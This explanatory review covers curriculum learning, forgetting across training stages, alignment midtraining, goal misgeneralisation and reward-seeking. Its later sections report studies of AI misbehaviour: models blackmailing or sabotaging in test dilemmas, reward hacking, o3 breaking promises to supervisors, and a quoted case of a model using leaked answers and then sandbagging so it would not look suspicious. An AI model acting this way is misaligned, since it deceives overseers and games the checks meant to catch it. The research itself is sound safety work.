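In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used artificial problems whose difficulty they could control exactly. They trained six models with 0.6 billion to 9 billion weights, using both imitation and reinforcement learning, and used the same number of updates for each ordering of the problems. In one task, they trained the models on arithmetic problems with one to five reasoning steps and then tested them on problems with up to 18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems with 11 or more steps, before and after reinforcement learning.

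| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69 | 75 | 76 |

Training helped a great deal in some cases, but the order of the tasks made almost no difference. The same was true for logic puzzles, and for orders that ran from hard to easy or mixed the difficulty levels.

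This seems to conflict with the calculation about wasted groups, but results from the study's other arithmetic task suggest an explanation. Before training, the smallest Llama model solved 59% of the problems that combined six facts or fewer, but only 4–10% of those that combined seven to ten. With eight attempts per problem, the lower rates would waste 43–72% of the groups for the harder problems. Yet after training in random order, the model solved 94–98% of the harder problems. The random mixture always included some easier problems, which apparently taught the model enough to start succeeding on the harder ones, so the easier problems didn't have to come first.

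Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, studied why ordering helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on three kinds of task, using the same amount of training for each schedule. A mixed schedule followed the curriculum but replaced half the examples at each stage with random ones.

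| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Their explanation concerns the end of the curriculum, when the model practises only the hardest problems and may forget how to solve easier ones. They measure how much practice at a hard level j helps at an easier level i:

relative transfer = (gᵢ · gⱼ) ÷ (gᵢ · gᵢ)

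Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the slopes of the error at the two levels, and the dot product is large when the slopes point in similar directions. A value of 0.5 means a small training step on hard problems reduces the error on easy ones about half as much as a step on easy problems would. A negative value means the step on hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones. Transfer from hard to easy was strong in Sudoku and much weaker in the other tasks, which fits the pure curriculum succeeding only in Sudoku. A schedule that brought back easier problems when transfer was weak scored 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%, better than all the fixed schedules.

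### Changing the problems too

The gains are larger when a curriculum also supplies new problems. Faro and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on dice probabilities and tested it on settings they had kept out of training. The table gives average accuracy over four runs after 500 training steps.

| How the program chose problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed set of levels | 31.9% |
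| By regret from the same fixed set | 31.2% |
| Fresh random levels, with no record of earlier results | 23.4% |
| By regret, adding random new levels | 33.5% |
| By regret, adding altered versions of existing levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Giving priority to the most useful levels in a fixed set brought no improvement. Almost all the gain came from creating new levels close to those the model could partly solve. The full method reached 72.6% on hard levels, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%. Training a fresh model on the generated levels in shuffled order would show how much the sequence contributed, but the table includes no such comparison.

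Cai and colleagues make a stronger claim. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, Cai and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. Their method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then adds a teacher's worked solutions for 20 of them. It then applies reinforcement learning to problems in a chosen range of difficulty. The whole process runs three times.

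Across five models and three mathematics tests, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a model had originally failed every attempt, 226 became solvable, but another 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were. Results varied by model, and for Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better on two of the three tests.

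These results show that the whole procedure can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but not that ordering is responsible, because the curriculum models also received the teacher's solutions and trained on selected problems. The measure can also count lucky guesses as solutions. Two of the tests come from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who made 256 random guesses per problem would get about 23% of such problems right, so a newly solved problem doesn't always mean that the model has learned to reason through it.

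### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains why the effects faded as models grew in the Pythia experiments, but it does not explain the post-training results. Jia and colleagues sorted problems by the model's surprise at the whole solution. Starting with the least surprising problems beat the opposite order on all five tests for the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight models, but the opposite order did better on four of the five for the 7-billion-weight model.

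The choice of difficulty measure explains some of the disagreement. Sorting by confidence worked best when the model started with the problems it was most confident about. Jia and colleagues call this a reverse curriculum, though those are arguably the easy problems for the model. A clearer measure doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Mordig and colleagues built every problem to an exact level of difficulty and found no consistent gain. Ding and Ye used a different measure for each task, so the effect of the measure can't be separated from the effect of the task in their results.

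The stage of training doesn't fully explain when ordering helps either. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage from ordering tasks by difficulty, with imitation or with reinforcement learning. A better predictor of large gains is whether the curriculum gives the model problems it would otherwise lack. In a broad mixture, the model can learn the easier problems first without an imposed order. If nearly every problem is too hard or already mastered, reordering them won't help much, but new problems of intermediate difficulty can.

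### Learning faster and learning more

A curriculum that only speeds up learning can appear to produce a better model if researchers stop training early. Suppose a model reaches its final accuracy of 80% after 1,000 steps with a curriculum and after 2,000 steps without one. A test at 1,000 steps would show a large advantage for the curriculum, but that advantage would later disappear. Mordig and colleagues compared results at the end of training and acknowledge that a curriculum might affect speed without changing the final score.

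Early tests can also miss a lasting difference. The Pythia models looked alike at 60 billion tokens but differed later. On the dice task, models trained on fixed sets of problems stopped improving after about 100 to 200 steps, while those trained with the full method kept improving until step 500. In Ding and Ye's mathematics experiment, which schedule performed best changed during training.

Better results on hard problems can also come from practising problems of similar difficulty. Faro and colleagues kept the exact test settings out of training, but their method could generate nearby ones. Mordig and colleagues set a stricter test by limiting practice to the lower levels, and training in random order improved results on harder problems as much as the curriculum did. There is less evidence on whether a curriculum for one kind of task helps with another. Jia and colleagues used several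 collections of mathematics problems, and Faro and colleagues tested each model on the type of puzzle it had practised, so neither study tested this.

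## Training in stages and what later stages erase

In many experiments on task order, a random mixture worked as well as a careful sequence, partly because it kept supplying both easy and hard problems. When a language model enters a new training stage, by contrast, most of the earlier data drops out, but training still changes the same weights that hold everything the model has learned. A skill can therefore disappear because training no longer exercises it, even if nothing in the new data contradicts it.

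### What each stage contributes

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but has had little practice at following instructions or using tools. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) of Nvidia point out that developers usually pretrain on passages of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and that these passages include almost no records of agents at work.

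One midtraining recipe for software agents uses passages of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough for many whole code repositories. About 65% of the data comes from ordinary software development, such as repositories and proposed changes with their discussions. The rest is pretraining data (20%), agents' transcripts (10%) and other long documents (5%).

The researchers gave identical fine-tuning to a model with 30 billion weights and to a copy that had first gone through 500 billion tokens of midtraining. On a test of repairing real software, the copy solved 64.5% of the problems and the original solved 60.7%. On a version with more programming languages, the copy scored 62.8% and the original 55.8%. Each comparison rests on one training run. The researchers did not try using the same tokens for more pretraining or fine-tuning, so the results cannot show how much the separate stage matters.

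Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning. The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between being able to carry out each step of a solution and having a realistic chance of producing the whole solution. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models performed every step reliably but never combined the steps correctly during practice, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. Giving the models a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps before reinforcement learning made large improvements possible.

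### How later training causes forgetting

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting as the rise in a model's error on pretraining text after fine-tuning. For small changes to the weights, they derive an approximation:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Pretraining ends near a low point of the error, where the slope is almost zero. How much the model forgets during fine-tuning then depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope steepens in the direction they move. Moving twice as far causes roughly four times as much forgetting, and halving the curvature roughly halves it. This approximation fails when the weights move a long way.

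*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed an 8-billion-weight model through four stages of post-training. The model practised mathematics, then answering questions with a search tool, then customer service in a simulated online shop with up to fifteen tools, and finally following precise instructions. The table gives its percentage score on a test of each skill after each stage.

| Latest stage | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
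|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

During the shop stage, the search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 and the mathematics score from 23.3 to 6.0, which put both close to the base model's level. Other transitions did little harm or even helped. The mathematics score barely fell during the search stage, and training on mathematics raised the search score from 13.3 to 22.0 before the model had been trained to search.

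Wang and colleagues also trained separate copies of the base model on one task each. The copy trained only in the online shop scored 19.3 in search, so the model that had learned to search and then trained in the shop was worse at searching than one that had never practised it. The gap was larger on single-step questions from two other collections, where the model that had learned to search scored 13.2 and the shop-only copy scored 32.2.

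Most of the partial recovery in the last stage, which contained no search tasks, could be the ordinary benefit of instruction training. The search score recovered by 19 points in the full sequence, while training another copy of the base model on instructions alone raised its score by 13 points, from 13.3 to 26.4. The recovery might still mean that the search skill had survived in the weights, but this comparison makes that less certain.

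To find where the model's behaviour had changed, the researchers took text it wrote after its mathematics stage and checked whether later versions still ranked the same next token first. Agreement stayed high where the earlier model had been confident, and most changes fell in the small share of places where it had been unsure. In an agent's transcripts, these places are often decisions, such as which search to try next, so a few changed tokens can alter the whole attempt.

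These results come from one model trained with one order of stages. Changing the order might show whether the shop tasks are unusually destructive or whether any third stage would have done similar damage.

### Replaying old data and mixing in new data early

The simplest remedy is replay, or continuing to train on some of the earlier data during the new stage. Nvidia's recipe devotes 20% of midtraining to replay. After 65 billion tokens of midtraining, the larger of its two models, with 120 billion weights, stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense. Raising the share to 40% gave no clear further benefit. Singhal and colleagues compared only these two shares, so their results do not show how much of the stability came from replay.

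Replay cannot make up for weight changes that are too large. At the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each change, the smaller model's score on a mathematics test fell from 79.7 to 78.8. At five times that rate, it fell to 61.7 despite replay. But in earlier runs, the lowest rate had produced smaller gains in software skills. The researchers chose the highest rate for the smaller model's main run because they prioritized those skills, and the lowest for the larger model to protect its general abilities.

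A developer can also add some of the later stage's data to pretraining. The model then starts the later stage with a lower error on that material, so its weights need to change less. But the developer has to know in advance what the later stage will teach, and a small dataset can do harm if it is repeated so often that the model memorises it.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. Pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning all minimise the same quantity:

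error = −average of log(probability the model gives to each training text)

Reinforcement learning fits the same formula if the training program treats the model's own correct answers as training text. If 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, each of those 4 gets a weight of 16 ÷ 4 = 4, and the wrong answers get zero. The developer can then draw on every source at once and change the proportions gradually. Conventional staged training is the special case in which one source has a 100% share until another suddenly replaces it.

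Song and colleagues tested this using a model with 124 million weights, trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles. The staged version trained on the text, then on the puzzles, and then with reinforcement learning. The mixed version began the puzzles towards the end of pretraining and kept them in the mixture during reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, the best mixed runs answered more puzzles correctly than the best staged runs and solved more within 16 attempts. The researchers also report that mixing can preserve broader abilities. Because the model is so small, these results are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a leading system.

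### Repairing a model afterwards

Wang and colleagues compared several ways to restore lost skills after the fourth stage. One is distillation, in which the final model (the student) attempts tasks from every stage, and the version saved at the end of the relevant stage (the teacher) supplies a target for each token. The basic measure of disagreement, summed over the possible next tokens, is:

student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

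At decisions, this measure only weakly penalizes a student for dropping one of the teacher's options. Suppose the teacher gives two equally good searches a probability of 0.5 each. A student that always chooses the first has a disagreement of only log 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two probabilities in the formula makes the disagreement grow without limit as the student's probability for the second search approaches zero. The researchers added this reversed measure wherever the teacher was unsure, which prevented the student from settling on one option too early.

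A second method replays behaviour instead of the original data. The four single-task copies generated transcripts, the researchers kept the successful ones, and the final model learned to imitate them. A third method averages the weights saved after the four stages. The last method freezes the weights of the model trained on the transcripts and trains a small set of additional weights for each task. Software then selects the set that matches the current tools and instructions.

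| Model | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy for each task | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With replayed transcripts | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaged weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Additional weights for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

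Of the first three methods, replaying transcripts restored search and mathematics best, but the instruction score fell by 31 points even though the transcripts included instruction tasks. This method also changed the weights most. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed them three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning or distillation did. Under the formula for forgetting, that would mean 9 to 49 times as much damage if the curvature were equal.

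Adding separate weights for each task came closest to matching the separate copies, because training for one task could not overwrite the weights reserved for another. This avoids the conflict between tasks but does not resolve it. Wang and colleagues have not tested the method on jobs that need several of the skills at once, or in surroundings that do not make clear which set of weights to use.

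### Making the weights less sensitive

Another approach is to reduce the curvature before the damage occurs. Watts and colleagues did this with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the slope there, and applies the resulting correction to the original weights. Training therefore tends to find weights that can move a little without raising the error much.

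In one experiment, researchers pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on computer code. When the models had learned the code equally well, their error on pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 with ordinary training and by 0.1 with the new method, which is 80% less forgetting. The benefit was smallest when the fine-tuning data was a collection of instructions, probably because it resembled the pretraining text most.

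The method roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, so the researchers also tested using it only late in training. They applied it during 50 billion tokens of midtraining to a model with 1 billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After later training on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one with standard midtraining. Higher learning rates during pretraining also reduced forgetting in the smaller models.

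These changes sometimes made the base model slightly worse at predicting text. By contrast, ordinary pretraining beyond a certain point kept improving the base model but made it more fragile. A developer who compares models only before post-training could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Whether values taught early hold up

Developers hope that training can also give a model values that guide it in situations its training examples didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested several ways to do this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of additional training.

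| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces a dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate set of automated audits. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it mainly made the original test less useful as a warning.

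The advice data's success depended on more than its subject. Claude had rewritten each response to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When trained on responses without that rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, close to the original 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. Those expectations may come partly from science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The researchers therefore trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

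In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Another described dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores cost and, among qualified crews, favours those with fewer voyages that year. They midtrained the model on 190 million tokens about one of these motives, trained it to follow instructions, and then trained it on 8,192 examples of the dispatcher's job.

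When both motives led to the same choice in every example, a model with 110 billion weights kept the motive from its documents. After reading about the charter, it followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the motives conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%.

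This is less strange than the contrast between 190 million tokens and 164 examples makes it seem, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives. Only the 164 distinguish between them, and they all favour the same side. A model that always chooses the cheapest crew gets every example right, while one that follows the charter gets 2% wrong. The result is still a practical warning, because real training data contains mistakes and unintended rewards. Both motives weakened when 10% of the examples favoured each side.

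Another experiment left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Models followed the five demonstrated rules with or without charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised the rate at which models followed them from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The improvement shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them. Singhal and colleagues found something similar with software skills. In an early experiment, midtraining raised a test score by 3.8 points, but by only 0.8 points when it didn't include agents' transcripts.

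### How far the findings disagree

Kutasov's experiment tested whether good behaviour would spread when the later training contained no examples that favoured blackmail. Baines and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included examples that contradicted the earlier lesson. Models are trained on a lot of text about why blackmail is wrong, but they cannot infer a missing rule of an invented charter from the other rules. That may explain why the unseen rules transferred less well, although most of the charter results come from a single training run per condition.

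Kutasov and colleagues had the most success when they combined principles with demonstrations, and Baines and colleagues similarly found midtraining useful alongside examples that covered all the rules. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), also of Anthropic, judged in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement fits the failure of training on cases that resembled the test. Training on the advice data was an exception in the situations that Anthropic's audits covered.

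The evidence conflicts most clearly on whether the effects of earlier training survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from training on documents and stories did persist. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training in reasoning. Anthropic said in its August 2026 description of its work on automating alignment training that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

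In the dispatcher experiments, charter documents raised rule-following by 34% when a 26-billion-parameter model learned the job from examples, but by only 8% when it was trained with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. With written reasoning, the documents' effect was moderate at first and shrank slightly during training. The model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, as it narrowed down the crews, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

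## When skills carry over but goals do not

In the dispatcher experiments, models could choose crews competently by either rule, and a small share of the examples determined which rule they used. Similarly, a system that moves from restricted training to wider conditions can keep its skills but use them for something its developers did not intend. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A goal here means an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings about, whether or not the network represents that outcome.

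### The coin and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated 100,000 levels for training, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

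The trained agent reliably reached the coin, which was always at the end of the level in training. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had different layouts, so the agent had needed a general skill at jumping and dodging. But going right always led to the coin, so the agent could succeed in training without learning to seek the coin itself.

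The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

A maze experiment suggests that 2% is not a general rule. The agent was a mouse that had to reach cheese, and because the cheese was always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position in every training maze, but only within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese. An agent may therefore learn more from a few levels that clearly separate two goals than from slight variation in all of them.

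In a third game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and an agent that picked up every key would do well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had.

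### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by two conditions. The agent's reward in the new setting is low, and on average its paths satisfy

p_agent(path) > p_device(path)

A path is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The left side is the probability that something pursuing a goal would produce that path, averaged over possible goals and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The right side is the same kind of average over fixed rules for reacting to the surroundings without a goal. The inequality holds when a goal explains the behaviour better than fixed rules do.

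The researchers checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had scripted. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as paths that led to its new position. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as occurring when a model in a new setting has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and does not achieve the intended one. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little further training would make it do the task well quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch.

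The definitions differ on some cases. Suppose the coin is on a ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it has never learned, and the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco's definition, because the reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed. Under Shah's definition, it is a lack of skill unless the agent could quickly learn the jump.

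Shah's definition also covers systems that never received a reward. The researchers prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten worked examples of simple sums. Each sum had two unknown quantities, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which had worked in all ten examples.

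### Incompetence and badly chosen rewards

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows how the failure differs from incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. In training, a second character visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the second character with one that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to stop. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

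A badly specified reward is a different problem, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highly on the reward its developers had written by circling endlessly and collecting points instead of finishing the race. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct throughout, but the agent scored poorly on it once the coin had moved.

### Why the reward cannot tell two goals apart

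A reinforcement learning program changes the weights using only the situations the agent encountered, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Suppose two reward rules, R and R′, agree everywhere in training:

R(situation, action) = R′(situation, action) for every situation and action that occurs in training

Replacing R with R′ would then leave every update unchanged, so training with the same random choices would produce the same weights. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the agent for reaching the spot in front of the end wall instead of the coin, they would have got the same agent. The earlier argument about two worlds with identical training data therefore applies to goals as well. More training of the same kind cannot help, because it adds no case in which the rules differ.

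When more than one goal fits the training, the goal an agent learns depends on the design of the network, the training method and chance. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that rely on simple features or that the agent achieves more often, as with collecting keys. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which could not have established whether it should follow colour or shape. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

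Training can also contain some evidence about the intended goal, but not enough. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster, and picking up a shield let it destroy a monster safely. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. Later in these longer games, it had often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of focusing on apples. It had eaten apples in training and had never received a reward for a shield, but always preferring shields would have worked well in such short games. A second agent, trained on games of 100 steps that included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

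An agent's own progress can also create the new conditions. In another game, the agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In versions where an empty forest could not grow back, the agent destroyed it permanently.

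### Reward hacking in language models

Language models often train on tasks graded by a program or another model, and these graders make mistakes. Reward hacking means scoring highly through actions the developers did not intend, such as writing a program that returns the answers a test expects without doing the calculation. A model that does this is exploiting a badly specified reward, as the circling boat did.

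*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might consider faking its test results, conclude that the grader would probably notice, and solve the task honestly. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and in training it looks the same as good behaviour. Once nobody grades the model's work, its reason for being honest no longer applies.

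Reward hacking may also affect behaviour far from the tasks where a model learned it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. It also cites the study when warning that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to take control of the reward process.

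*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour clearly increased when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. The increase was much smaller when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, even though those models hacked too. This suggests that the harm depends partly on how the training presents hacking. The researchers also tried using artificial documents to teach the model beforehand that hacking was acceptable. The model then endorsed this idea even under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

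The models sometimes refer directly to graders or inspectors in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

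They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as two ways of building a list. A language model wrote thousands of artificial news articles, memos and papers about who preferred which style. One copy of the tested model trained on documents in which the grader rewarded style A and users preferred style B. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

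gap = share of programs in style A from the first copy − share in style A from the second copy

If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points, and the model tends to side with the grader. A negative gap means it sides with users. For most comparisons, the researchers used log odds instead of percentages, because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

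The documents had to include a second party because of a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents saying that European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed the law, so it adopted the style. A model might likewise follow the grader's preference only because it assumes that users share it. Making the two parties' preferences conflict rules out that explanation. The researchers also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

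They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, increased during the run. Comparisons between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed relatively little.

Another test involved honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

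| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first column for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. Whatever the leadership wanted, the late version usually did the opposite. It had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. After training on either set, the early version broke the promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect this is because both sets discuss honesty so much.

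Training a model to cheat on tests had an even clearer effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, but training this model to hack rewards seems to have made it more reward-seeking.

The result for o3 may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and one negative result cannot show whether the difference came from the model, the kind of reinforcement learning or the amount of it. It is still some evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically lead to reward-seeking.

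### Whether varied training solves the problem

Moving the coin in a few training levels helped, and longer training games corrected the preference for shields. Domain randomisation similarly varies the training conditions to make a robot's skills robust. A developer might therefore hope that a language model trained on enough different tasks would learn the intended goal, because fewer wrong goals would fit them all.

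*Physics of RL*, a post that explores a simple mathematical model, gives a reason to doubt this. It hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

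A trait can spread even if the reward rule never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose each attempt either has the trait or lacks it, and attempts become more common in proportion to their success. If p is the share of attempts with the trait, the equation becomes:

change in p = p × (1 − p) × (success rate with the trait − success rate without it) ÷ average success rate

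For example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The average success rate is 44%, so after one round the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.07, from 20% to about 27%. In the paper's simulations, the reward rule stayed the same throughout, and traits spread if they happened to accompany good actions and declined if they accompanied bad ones.

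The variety of training environments could matter because it changes how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose a developer can run a million attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 100,000 attempts in each, which is plenty for learning that environment's particular tricks. If they are split among 10,000 environments, the model gets only 100 attempts in each, but it could still get better at working out what the grader checks over all million attempts.

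The toy model in *Physics of RL* represents this competition. Each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a direct approach, and the model gets better at whichever it uses. Some of the improvement transfers to other environments. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills, it dominates once there are enough environments. This can happen even if reward-seeking was very rare at the start, although the rarer it was, the more environments are needed.

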